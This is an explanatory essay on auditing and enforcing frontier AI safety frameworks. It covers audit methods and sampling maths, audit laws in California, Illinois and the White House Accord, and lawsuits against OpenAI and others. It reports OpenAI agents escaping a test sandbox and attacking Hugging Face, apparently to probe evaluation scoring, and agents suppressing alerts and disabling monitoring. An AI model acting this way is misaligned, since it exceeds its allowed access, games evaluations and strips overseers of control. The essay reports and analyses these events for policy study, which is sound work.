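In a compliance audit, an independent examiner uses internal evidence to check whether a company followed stated rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a review of whether the framework is adequate. It calls voluntary checks "reviews" and keeps "audit" mainly for legally required checks and more formal work. A technical evaluation tests a model directly, for instance by giving it simulated networks to break into.

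Alder, the invented company with the fifty-question quiz, would pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy review. An evaluator might still find that its latest model can't break into anything, but that would be luck. If Alder then advertised itself as "independently audited", customers would need to know whether the auditor had checked its compliance, the adequacy of its framework, or the model itself.

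Some proposals combine the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify companies' safety and security claims and also judge each company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Such an audit could fail Alder for using a bad test even though Alder kept every promise. It would also cover more than most safety frameworks do, including ordinary errors that harm users and social effects such as addiction to AI.

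### From scope to published summary

A compliance audit of Birch, the invented company that restricted one model and openly sold another with the same score, might start with Birch and its auditor agreeing on the scope. They would settle the period, the models and internal deployments to cover, and the version of the framework in force on each date. The auditor should be free to widen the scope if it finds reason to, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Otherwise Birch could negotiate a scope that leaves out a problem it already knows about.

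The auditor then needs to turn the framework's promises into things it can check. It could grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves vague ones open to interpretation. Homewood and colleagues also describe a more exact method, common in finance, that breaks each promise into "controls" the auditor can check with a yes or no. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release.

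A weakness of this method is that the company or a firm it hires normally writes the controls before the review. If Birch turns its rule about "substantial" help to attackers into the control "the committee records whether the help is substantial", both of its contradictory memos will pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the criteria themselves. That would be fairer to the public, though Birch could reasonably object if an auditor added a duty that isn't in the framework. The auditor can also report that it couldn't determine compliance and name the wording that Birch needs to fix.

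Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational, such as staff interviews, team messages and watching people do the work
- technical, such as evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests

At Birch, the minutes would show that the committee met, and approval emails would show whether it decided before or after the sales team announced the release. Interviews could reveal whether members had read the test results, and system logs could show whether the restriction on Birch-5 blocked unvetted customers. The auditor could also compare the March and September memos, which outsiders can't do, and search the messages from March for any mention of the large customer who was waiting.

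More convincing evidence is often more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so companies have reason to be careful about access. To reduce the risk, they can have auditors read documents in a supervised room and log every file they open. Some checks, such as confirming that a committee met, don't require a copy of the model weights.

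Before the report is final, Birch should be able to correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions. The full report goes to Birch's board and perhaps to a regulator, and the public gets a summary. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write the summary, as often happens in finance, because a company that writes its own can leave out the bad findings. They also suggest deciding beforehand which findings would delay a release. A company that waits for the results is more likely to decide that the findings are minor.

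In the least demanding review the paper describes, an accounting firm would read high-level documents. The company would announce that a review took place, perhaps without giving the result, and wouldn't have to delay anything. According to the paper, leading developers could manage this much, or somewhat more, in a first review. It may be useful practice for the company, but the public would learn almost nothing, since a company that failed could make the same announcement.

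### How much sixty clean decisions prove

Auditors can't read every file, so they often check a random sample. Suppose Birch made 2,000 decisions under its framework in a year, most of them routine, such as whether a small update needed new tests. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds no breach. Birch may still have broken its rules. If 3 per cent of its decisions were breaches, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in six.

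If the true breach rate is p, the chance that all 60 decisions are clean is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor sets that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is therefore about 5 per cent, or nearly 100 of Birch's 2,000 decisions. Dividing three by the sample size gives almost the same answer. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 decisions with no breaches. If the auditor had found one breach among the 60, the bound would have been nearly 8 per cent.

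This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it sees. If missing paperwork or vague wording makes it miss half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to nearly 10 per cent.

Random sampling will probably miss the most important decisions because there are so few of them. Suppose four of the 2,000 decisions were about whether a new model had crossed a capability threshold, and Birch broke its rules in one of the four. A random sample of 60 has a 3 per cent chance of including that decision and an 89 per cent chance of missing all four. If Birch had no other breaches, its overall breach rate would be 0.05 per cent. The auditor could then truthfully report that the rate was probably below 5 per cent while missing a breach that could have led to a catastrophe.

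The auditor should therefore examine all four threshold decisions and sample only the routine ones. If all four are clean, the auditor knows that Birch kept its rules in those cases, but knows little about whether it will do so in the next one. Treated as a sample of how Birch makes such decisions, four clean results give an upper bound of 53 per cent on the rate at which it breaks its rules. For rare decisions, the auditor learns more from how the committee reached each one, such as whether it saw the raw results and how it answered anyone who disagreed.

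A sample also can't include decisions that are missing from the list it is drawn from. If an engineer decided informally that a model was too similar to its predecessor to need testing, Birch's list may omit that decision. The auditor can rebuild part of the list from release dates, training runs and access records. The auditor should also sample from the whole year, because staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know a review is coming.

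### What employees can add

Employees are often the best source on what is missing from the records. Someone who attended the March meeting at Birch could tell the auditor that the committee had agreed on the outcome the day before, or that the minutes left out a colleague's objection. The auditor can then look for messages from that time and question other attendees separately. An uncorroborated interview is weak evidence of a breach, but it can lead the auditor to other evidence.

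According to research cited by Homewood and colleagues, employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management. But they may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. A whole team may also have a financial reason not to mention a skipped test if a successful release would raise the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions from management about what staff may disclose.

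The law may not protect an employee who talks to an auditor. California's SB 53 protects reports to certain officials and colleagues, and an outside auditor doesn't obviously count as either. A company could fill this gap by promising in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell the auditor. It could also let the auditor choose whom to interview, since managers would probably pick the people who are happiest with how things went.

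### How much an auditor takes on trust

An auditor's confidence in its conclusions depends on how much it accepted on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate that confidence. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

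"Frontier AI Auditing" says that AI Assurance Levels 3 and 4 (AAL-3 and AAL-4) are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. An AAL-1 audit is therefore good at finding honest mistakes, forgotten tests and careless paperwork, but it would be much less reliable if the company edited its logs before handing them over.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. An audit of OpenAI finished in June 2026 would have examined a company with much lighter duties than it had in September, after it had declared Astra Critical. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated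 monitoring of the systems that change fastest.

### The access that companies have given so far

External reviews of Anthropic's risk reports may reveal more than the annual check on its procedures, because reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about the danger. But even a very critical review wouldn't by itself stop a release, since the chief executive normally still makes that decision.

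METR's review of OpenAI in August 2026 shows what inside access can add after an incident. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July intrusion into its systems, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Their motive matters for deciding what to fix. But METR called its investigation brief, and reconstructing one incident doesn't check whether a company followed its framework all year. If a company invites reviewers only after a public failure, the failures nobody noticed also go unexamined.

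Embedded evaluators could fill some of that gap. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's first four outside organisations began work in November. Evaluators who stay for months can see ordinary working practice, which is harder to fake than a week of good practice before an annual visit. They can also ask about decisions while people still remember them.

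Most of the work by OpenAI's assessors will probably be closer to technical evaluation than to a compliance audit. They might find that a monitor works well without asking whether the framework required OpenAI to install it six months earlier. They also depend on OpenAI for desks, data and permission to return. Even if no money is involved, an organisation that studies frontier models has a lot to lose if a developer ends its access.

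### Audit rules in Illinois, California and Washington

Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, while California has begun by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bans unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This would probably include an audit of a framework that SB 53 makes binding, but it might not include one of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy if Anthropic is right that the policy isn't how it meets its legal duties.

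A registered auditor's report must explain whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit. It must also list matters the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This second requirement is one of the law's best provisions, because if a company withheld its logs, the auditor would have to disclose that. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

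The other law creates a voluntary, more demanding status for auditors, called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for this status, which must consider technical expertise and independence, and the procedures for suspending an organisation. Developers don't have to hire one. They have an incentive to, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's note on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also hurt the company's case, for instance if the auditor had warned about the fault that later caused the harm.

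Nine days later, Newsom tried to speed this up with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites both recent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons, and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. The order brings forward the criteria for verification organisations from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the main work on the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

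The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on much stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists proposals to place verification organisations inside frontier companies and to require outside verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies prepare under state law. The order itself does not impose either requirement on developers. If the legislature adopted the second proposal, California would no longer have to depend on whistleblowers and contradictions between documents to learn that a company had broken its framework.

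The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways
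2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the teams' and auditors' reports

The Accord's audit structure is sensible and familiar from finance. The auditor reports to directors as well as to the managers whose work it criticises. But the signatories share no auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and they will develop the standards among themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that they don't have to publish the results. An auditor could also do everything the Accord describes without reading the company's safety framework, because it assesses whether the controls work, not whether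 the company kept its published promises.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards testable, but each company could also settle on standards that its auditor can easily confirm.

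| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an audit? | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | No | The six signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| What does the auditor examine? | The developer's compliance | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Whether internal controls, monitoring and detection work |
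| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The developer, which must use a registered auditor for covered audits from 2029 | The developer |
| What if there is no audit? | Civil penalty | No penalty under these two laws | No penalty |

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

In all three regimes, the company hires its own examiner. California's SB 813 explicitly lets a verification organisation take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under the state's AB 1405, reasonable pay doesn't by itself compromise an auditor's independence.

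Banning fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but auditors still want to be hired again next year. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be too generous to large clients they want to keep, especially in concentrated markets, and that small audit firms are the most affected. Few markets are as concentrated as frontier AI, and a specialist firm that lost one of the Accord's six signatories as a client might lose a large part of its income. A big accounting firm could more easily afford the loss, but it knows much less about AI. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a model evaluation firm, which would help more with expertise than with incentives.

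Someone other than the company could pay for or choose its auditors. New York will charge large developers to fund its oversight office, and a similar levy could pay for auditors assigned by a state. Anthropic has partly done this by letting its Trust approve the reviewers of its risk reports. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win such work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their claims about how much auditing is needed should be read with care, though the rules they propose would also restrict their own organisations.

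Past or future jobs at the audited company can compromise an auditor as easily as fees can. AB 1405 bars people from working on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors. Developers hire many of the people who understand frontier models, so a long ban might make auditors hard to recruit, but the law could at least have required auditors to disclose such moves.

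California also forbids auditors from examining systems that they materially designed or operated, which could affect embedded evaluators. If one of OpenAI's assessors only recommends a better monitor, it can probably still audit that monitor, but if it helps build the monitor, another firm should do the audit.

Who controls publication may matter more than who pays or selects the auditor. An auditor that has to publish its evidence risks its reputation if it is lenient, but a client can ignore even a strict auditor if no one else sees the report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence what the assessors publish and when. Companies need to remove details that would help an attacker, but they don't need the power to withhold the conclusion.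 A contract could let the company redact specific passages for security while guaranteeing that the auditor will publish its overall finding, the level of assurance and a list of what it wasn't allowed to see.

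## What regulators and courts have done

An auditor can find that a company broke its framework, but only a regulator or a court can make the company pay for the breach or change what it does. There are six main legal routes:

- a state attorney general can seek a fine under a framework law such as SB 53
- an attorney general, or sometimes a private party, can sue over an unfair or deceptive business practice
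- a government can sue over a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can investigate companies and take them to court
- the European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act
- people whom an AI system has harmed can sue for compensation

To get a company fined under SB 53, the attorney general has to show that it violated a duty in the act, such as the duty to follow its own framework. A deception claim can rest on any public statement likely to mislead people, including a blog post or a voluntary policy. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so the company need not have promised anything. A company that puts some commitments in a voluntary document, as Anthropic does, may therefore avoid an SB 53 fine for breaking them but still face a deception claim.

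### The Hugging Face incident and the state's investigation

In July 2026, during a test of cyber capability, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and gained access to parts of its systems. No human had directed them to. OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It announced its agents' role on 21 July.

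State officials reacted within two weeks. In early August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, which his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry.

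On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its agents act against instructions, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But California alleges that over the next two months OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

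Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can hold many briefings and still not hand over the logs that would let investigators check what it told them.

### The promises that California calls misleading

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

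In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public in three ways. OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly, that it tested them in sandboxes (isolated research environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage, and that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI actually "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing even when the evidence showed that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

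That last allegation is about adherence, and to judge it a court would need the same internal evidence as an auditor. OpenAI might have monitored the products it sold very closely and its research models hardly at all, in which case a general statement about monitoring could be true of the products but misleading about the research models.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cited this report in the lawsuit, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

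California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it unprecedented. In an August interview that CBS News quotes in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, supported OpenAI, saying he thought it was the first time something so autonomous had done anything like it. But an attack can be foreseeable even if it is the first of its kind. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and it was testing these agents because it thought they might be good at carrying them out.

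The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or overlooked signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Proof of this would be the state's stronger evidence. Ignoring the signs would be much worse than overlooking them, but either would be hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight.

### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

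IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some cases may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. California disagrees, citing a June case in which an OpenAI agent got into non-public data on an Australian government health statistics site.

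A count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI treated as a loss of control and how many tests it ran, but it weakens any suggestion that the July incident was a freak event. If a company's own count becomes central to a lawsuit against it, the next company may define "loss of control" more narrowly or look less hard for such incidents. A regulator can reduce that risk by treating concealment more severely than the incident itself, which may be one reason California emphasizes the alleged stonewalling so heavily.

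### What the state wants, and whether it relies on SB 53

California brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

OpenAI could answer that tests of dangerous capabilities have great social value and must carry some risk, because testers need to see what a model can do with its safeguards removed. That would be a reason to run the tests, but it wouldn't justify running them in an insecure sandbox. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained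 through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement), and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The complaint does not mention SB 53 in its opening pages or in its caption, which cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and so lets a plaintiff bring in a breach of another statute. But SB 53 is not one of the two main claims, even though the defendant is a large frontier developer that allegedly broke its own policies.

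The opening pages don't explain this choice, so any explanation is an inference. The most convincing one is that SB 53's penalty clause lets the state collect a fine but not make a company change how it tests models, which is what Bonta says he wants. SB 53 also fits the case poorly because its frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported harm from the attack on the scale that the act's definition requires. The state could argue that the same failure might have been catastrophic with another target, but it would have to win that argument first. To show a breach, it would also need to identify a specific duty in OpenAI's framework, whereas a deception claim lets it use everything OpenAI said in public.

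If these inferences are right, the first major state case about a frontier developer's safety procedures relies mainly on laws much older than frontier AI. SB 53 may still have helped the case indirectly, since it requires companies to publish statements that a prosecutor can compare with their conduct.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

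There is good evidence that other companies share the problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

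The reply has a drawback as a defence, though, because the more widely laboratories recognised the problem, the easier it is for California to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it. A driver can't usually escape a speeding ticket by pointing out that other cars were going just as fast. The complaint about unequal treatment works better as a question for regulators than as an answer to the allegations.

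The claims in the case were still allegations in late November. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees two possible benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before a trial.

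### The suit against five companies

Four days before California sued, four non-profits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. Like California, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they ask only for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

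In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs base much of their opening argument on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite a document that Anthropic filed on 10 November to sell shares to the public, in which it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and "must be stopped".

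California accuses OpenAI of telling the public that its testing was safer than it was. The non-profits say that the companies have told everyone how dangerous their work is and continued anyway. A company could do both, by being frank about long-term dangers and misleading about its current controls. The non-profits' complaint is harder to turn into a court order. A judge can tell OpenAI to fix a sandbox, but it is much less clear what a judge should tell five companies to do about a 25 per cent chance of disaster, short of closing their main business.

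Unlike an attorney general, a private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. None of the four plaintiff groups runs Hugging Face, but they may be able to point to money they spent responding to the companies' conduct. The defendants will probably contest this before the court considers the arguments about sandboxes.

### Florida, the FTC and Europe

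Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, in a case about ChatGPT's users. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and names Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and disgorgement.

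In October, eight more states, both Republican and Democratic, sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. People who say the chatbot harmed them have also sued, and more than 30 of those suits concern one mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases are about what a model told people, so they bear more on usage policies and behaviour specifications than on safety frameworks. But if a court rules that calling a product "safe" is a promise a state can enforce, developers will choose their words more carefully everywhere, including in their frameworks.

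A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories for possible dangers to consumers, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Singh called the inquiry the first official American enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. It was still open on 17 November, and Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years. She describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If Axios is right, the FTC's interest extended beyond that attack from the start.

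In Europe, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models since 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. It can start by requesting information, and on this point European law is stricter than California's has been in practice so far. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, as heavily as one that breaks the safety rules. If a developer gave the Commission the kind of answer California says OpenAI gave Bonta, that answer alone could lead to a large fine. But the Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which SB 53 doesn't require for a breach of a framework.

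| Who is acting | Against whom | On what basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| Public Citizen and three other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | Filed 12 November 2026 |
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, nuisance and other claims | Filed 1 June 2026 |
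| Fifteen states led by Iowa | OpenAI | Demand to preserve records and provide information | Seeking information on 1 October 2026 |
| FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories | Consumer protection | Inquiry open on 17 November 2026 |
| European Commission | X, over Grok | Digital Services Act | Investigation open on 3 December 2026 |

### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company only if the company expects it to cost more than the breach would save. The expected cost is roughly:

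expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × fine

Suppose Birch, the invented company with the two similar models, has revenue of $20 billion a year and is thinking of skipping a test that its framework promises. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that the attorney general finds out and, if he does, a 50 per cent chance that he can prove it. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $150,000 (0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million). Birch takes in that much revenue in about four minutes, and the full $1 million in about 26 minutes.

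Suppose the test would delay a release by two weeks and cost Birch 5 per cent of its revenue for that period, or about $38 million. Even if Birch were certain to pay the full fine, it would save about $37 million by skipping the test, so more inspectors and whistleblowers wouldn't change this. Under the European maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, Birch would risk $600 million. It would then expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thought the chance of paying that fine was higher than about 6 per cent.

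The penalties in California's suit against OpenAI are $2,500 each, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against each of the two defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it instead counted 100,000 customers who had read a misleading statement, again against each defendant, the total would be $500 million. A company can't know in advance which method a court will choose, and that uncertainty may deter it more than SB 53's fixed maximum does.

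Outsiders probably have little chance of detecting what happens inside a company. Reuters reports that AI firms have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Regulators will also have more models to watch. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Unless the attorney general's staff grows, each model will get less attention.

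### Delay, disclosure and lost profits

Companies also risk court orders, which can cost them far more than fines. If a court ordered Birch to hold back its next model for three months while it rebuilt its testing environment, the delay would cost about $250 million on the same assumptions. Even a 5 per cent chance of such an order has an expected cost of about $12 million, some 80 times the expected fine under SB 53. An injunction also addresses the danger directly, whereas a company can pay a fine and leave its testing environment unchanged.

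Courts aren't well placed to write security standards. An order to provide "adequate" monitoring would be as vague as the frameworks, and a precise one could be out of date within months. A judge could appoint an outside expert to check compliance, which would give OpenAI something close to a compulsory auditor.

In theory, disgorgement should be the best deterrent because it grows with the company's gain. If skipping a test earned Birch $38 million, the court could take $38 million. But someone has to work out which profits came from the misconduct. That is hard for a product that went on sale early, and much harder for the experimental models in the OpenAI case, one of which wasn't on sale at all. California would have to show how lax testing helped OpenAI make money elsewhere, perhaps by speeding up its later models.

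A lawsuit can also hurt a company long before a judgment. Customers who read that a company lost control of its agents 80 times may hesitate to let those agents into their networks, and investors may ask for a lower share price. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares add another legal risk, because investors can also sue a company that misleads them about its safety problems.

OpenAI's conduct in August fits the view that fines are the smaller part of the pressure on companies. It paused some training for two weeks before anyone had sued it over the attack, and the pause probably cost it far more than $1 million. Public alarm, worried staff and the prospect of more incidents also gave it reasons to pause, so we can't tell how much the threat of legal action added.

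### Do regulators treat like companies alike?

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is about whether California enforces the law consistently. The state sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, although other developers had reported similar behaviour. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so jurisdiction doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

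Other explanations are reasonable. The Hugging Face attack went on for days and involved hundreds of agents. If California is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI was also less cooperative than it should have been, and regulators often go easier on companies that answer their questions. Or the state may have picked its strongest case first, since a regulator with limited staff can't file five lawsuits at once.

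Party politics is a weak explanation. Bonta is a Democrat, but the states demanding OpenAI's records include Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah. California's financial interest in AI would be more likely to make it lenient than harsh. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That might make a governor or legislature reluctant to act against either company, but it doesn't explain why the attorney general would choose one over the other.

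To test for unequal treatment, an outsider would need a list of comparable incidents at every developer. For each incident, the list would record how many outside systems the agents entered, what they did there, how soon the company noticed, when it told the victims and the public, and how it answered investigators. It would also record what the regulator did, including whether it closed the case without action. Regulators rarely publish the cases they close this way, so outsiders usually see only the ones that led to lawsuits. Bonta's office announced its Hugging Face investigation but wouldn't say whether it was looking into the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders can't compare how it handled two complaints about the same company.

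Raw counts would be misleading here too. Suppose Alder, the company with the fifty-question quiz, reports 80 losses of control in four million test runs, while Birch reports 20 in 200,000. Alder has four times as many incidents, but Birch loses control five times as often per test run. If the regulator sues Alder for its higher count, it will punish the more careful company. The regulator would also have to check that both companies define a loss of control in the same way and look for it equally hard.

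The FTC has less of this problem because it is questioning the whole industry. If it sends every lab the same questions, the answers could provide much of the missing data. California could likewise send Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI the questions it put to OpenAI. If those companies report equally serious incidents and the state takes no action, OpenAI's complaint will look much stronger than it does now, three weeks after a first lawsuit.

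## Governing procedures without dictating outputs

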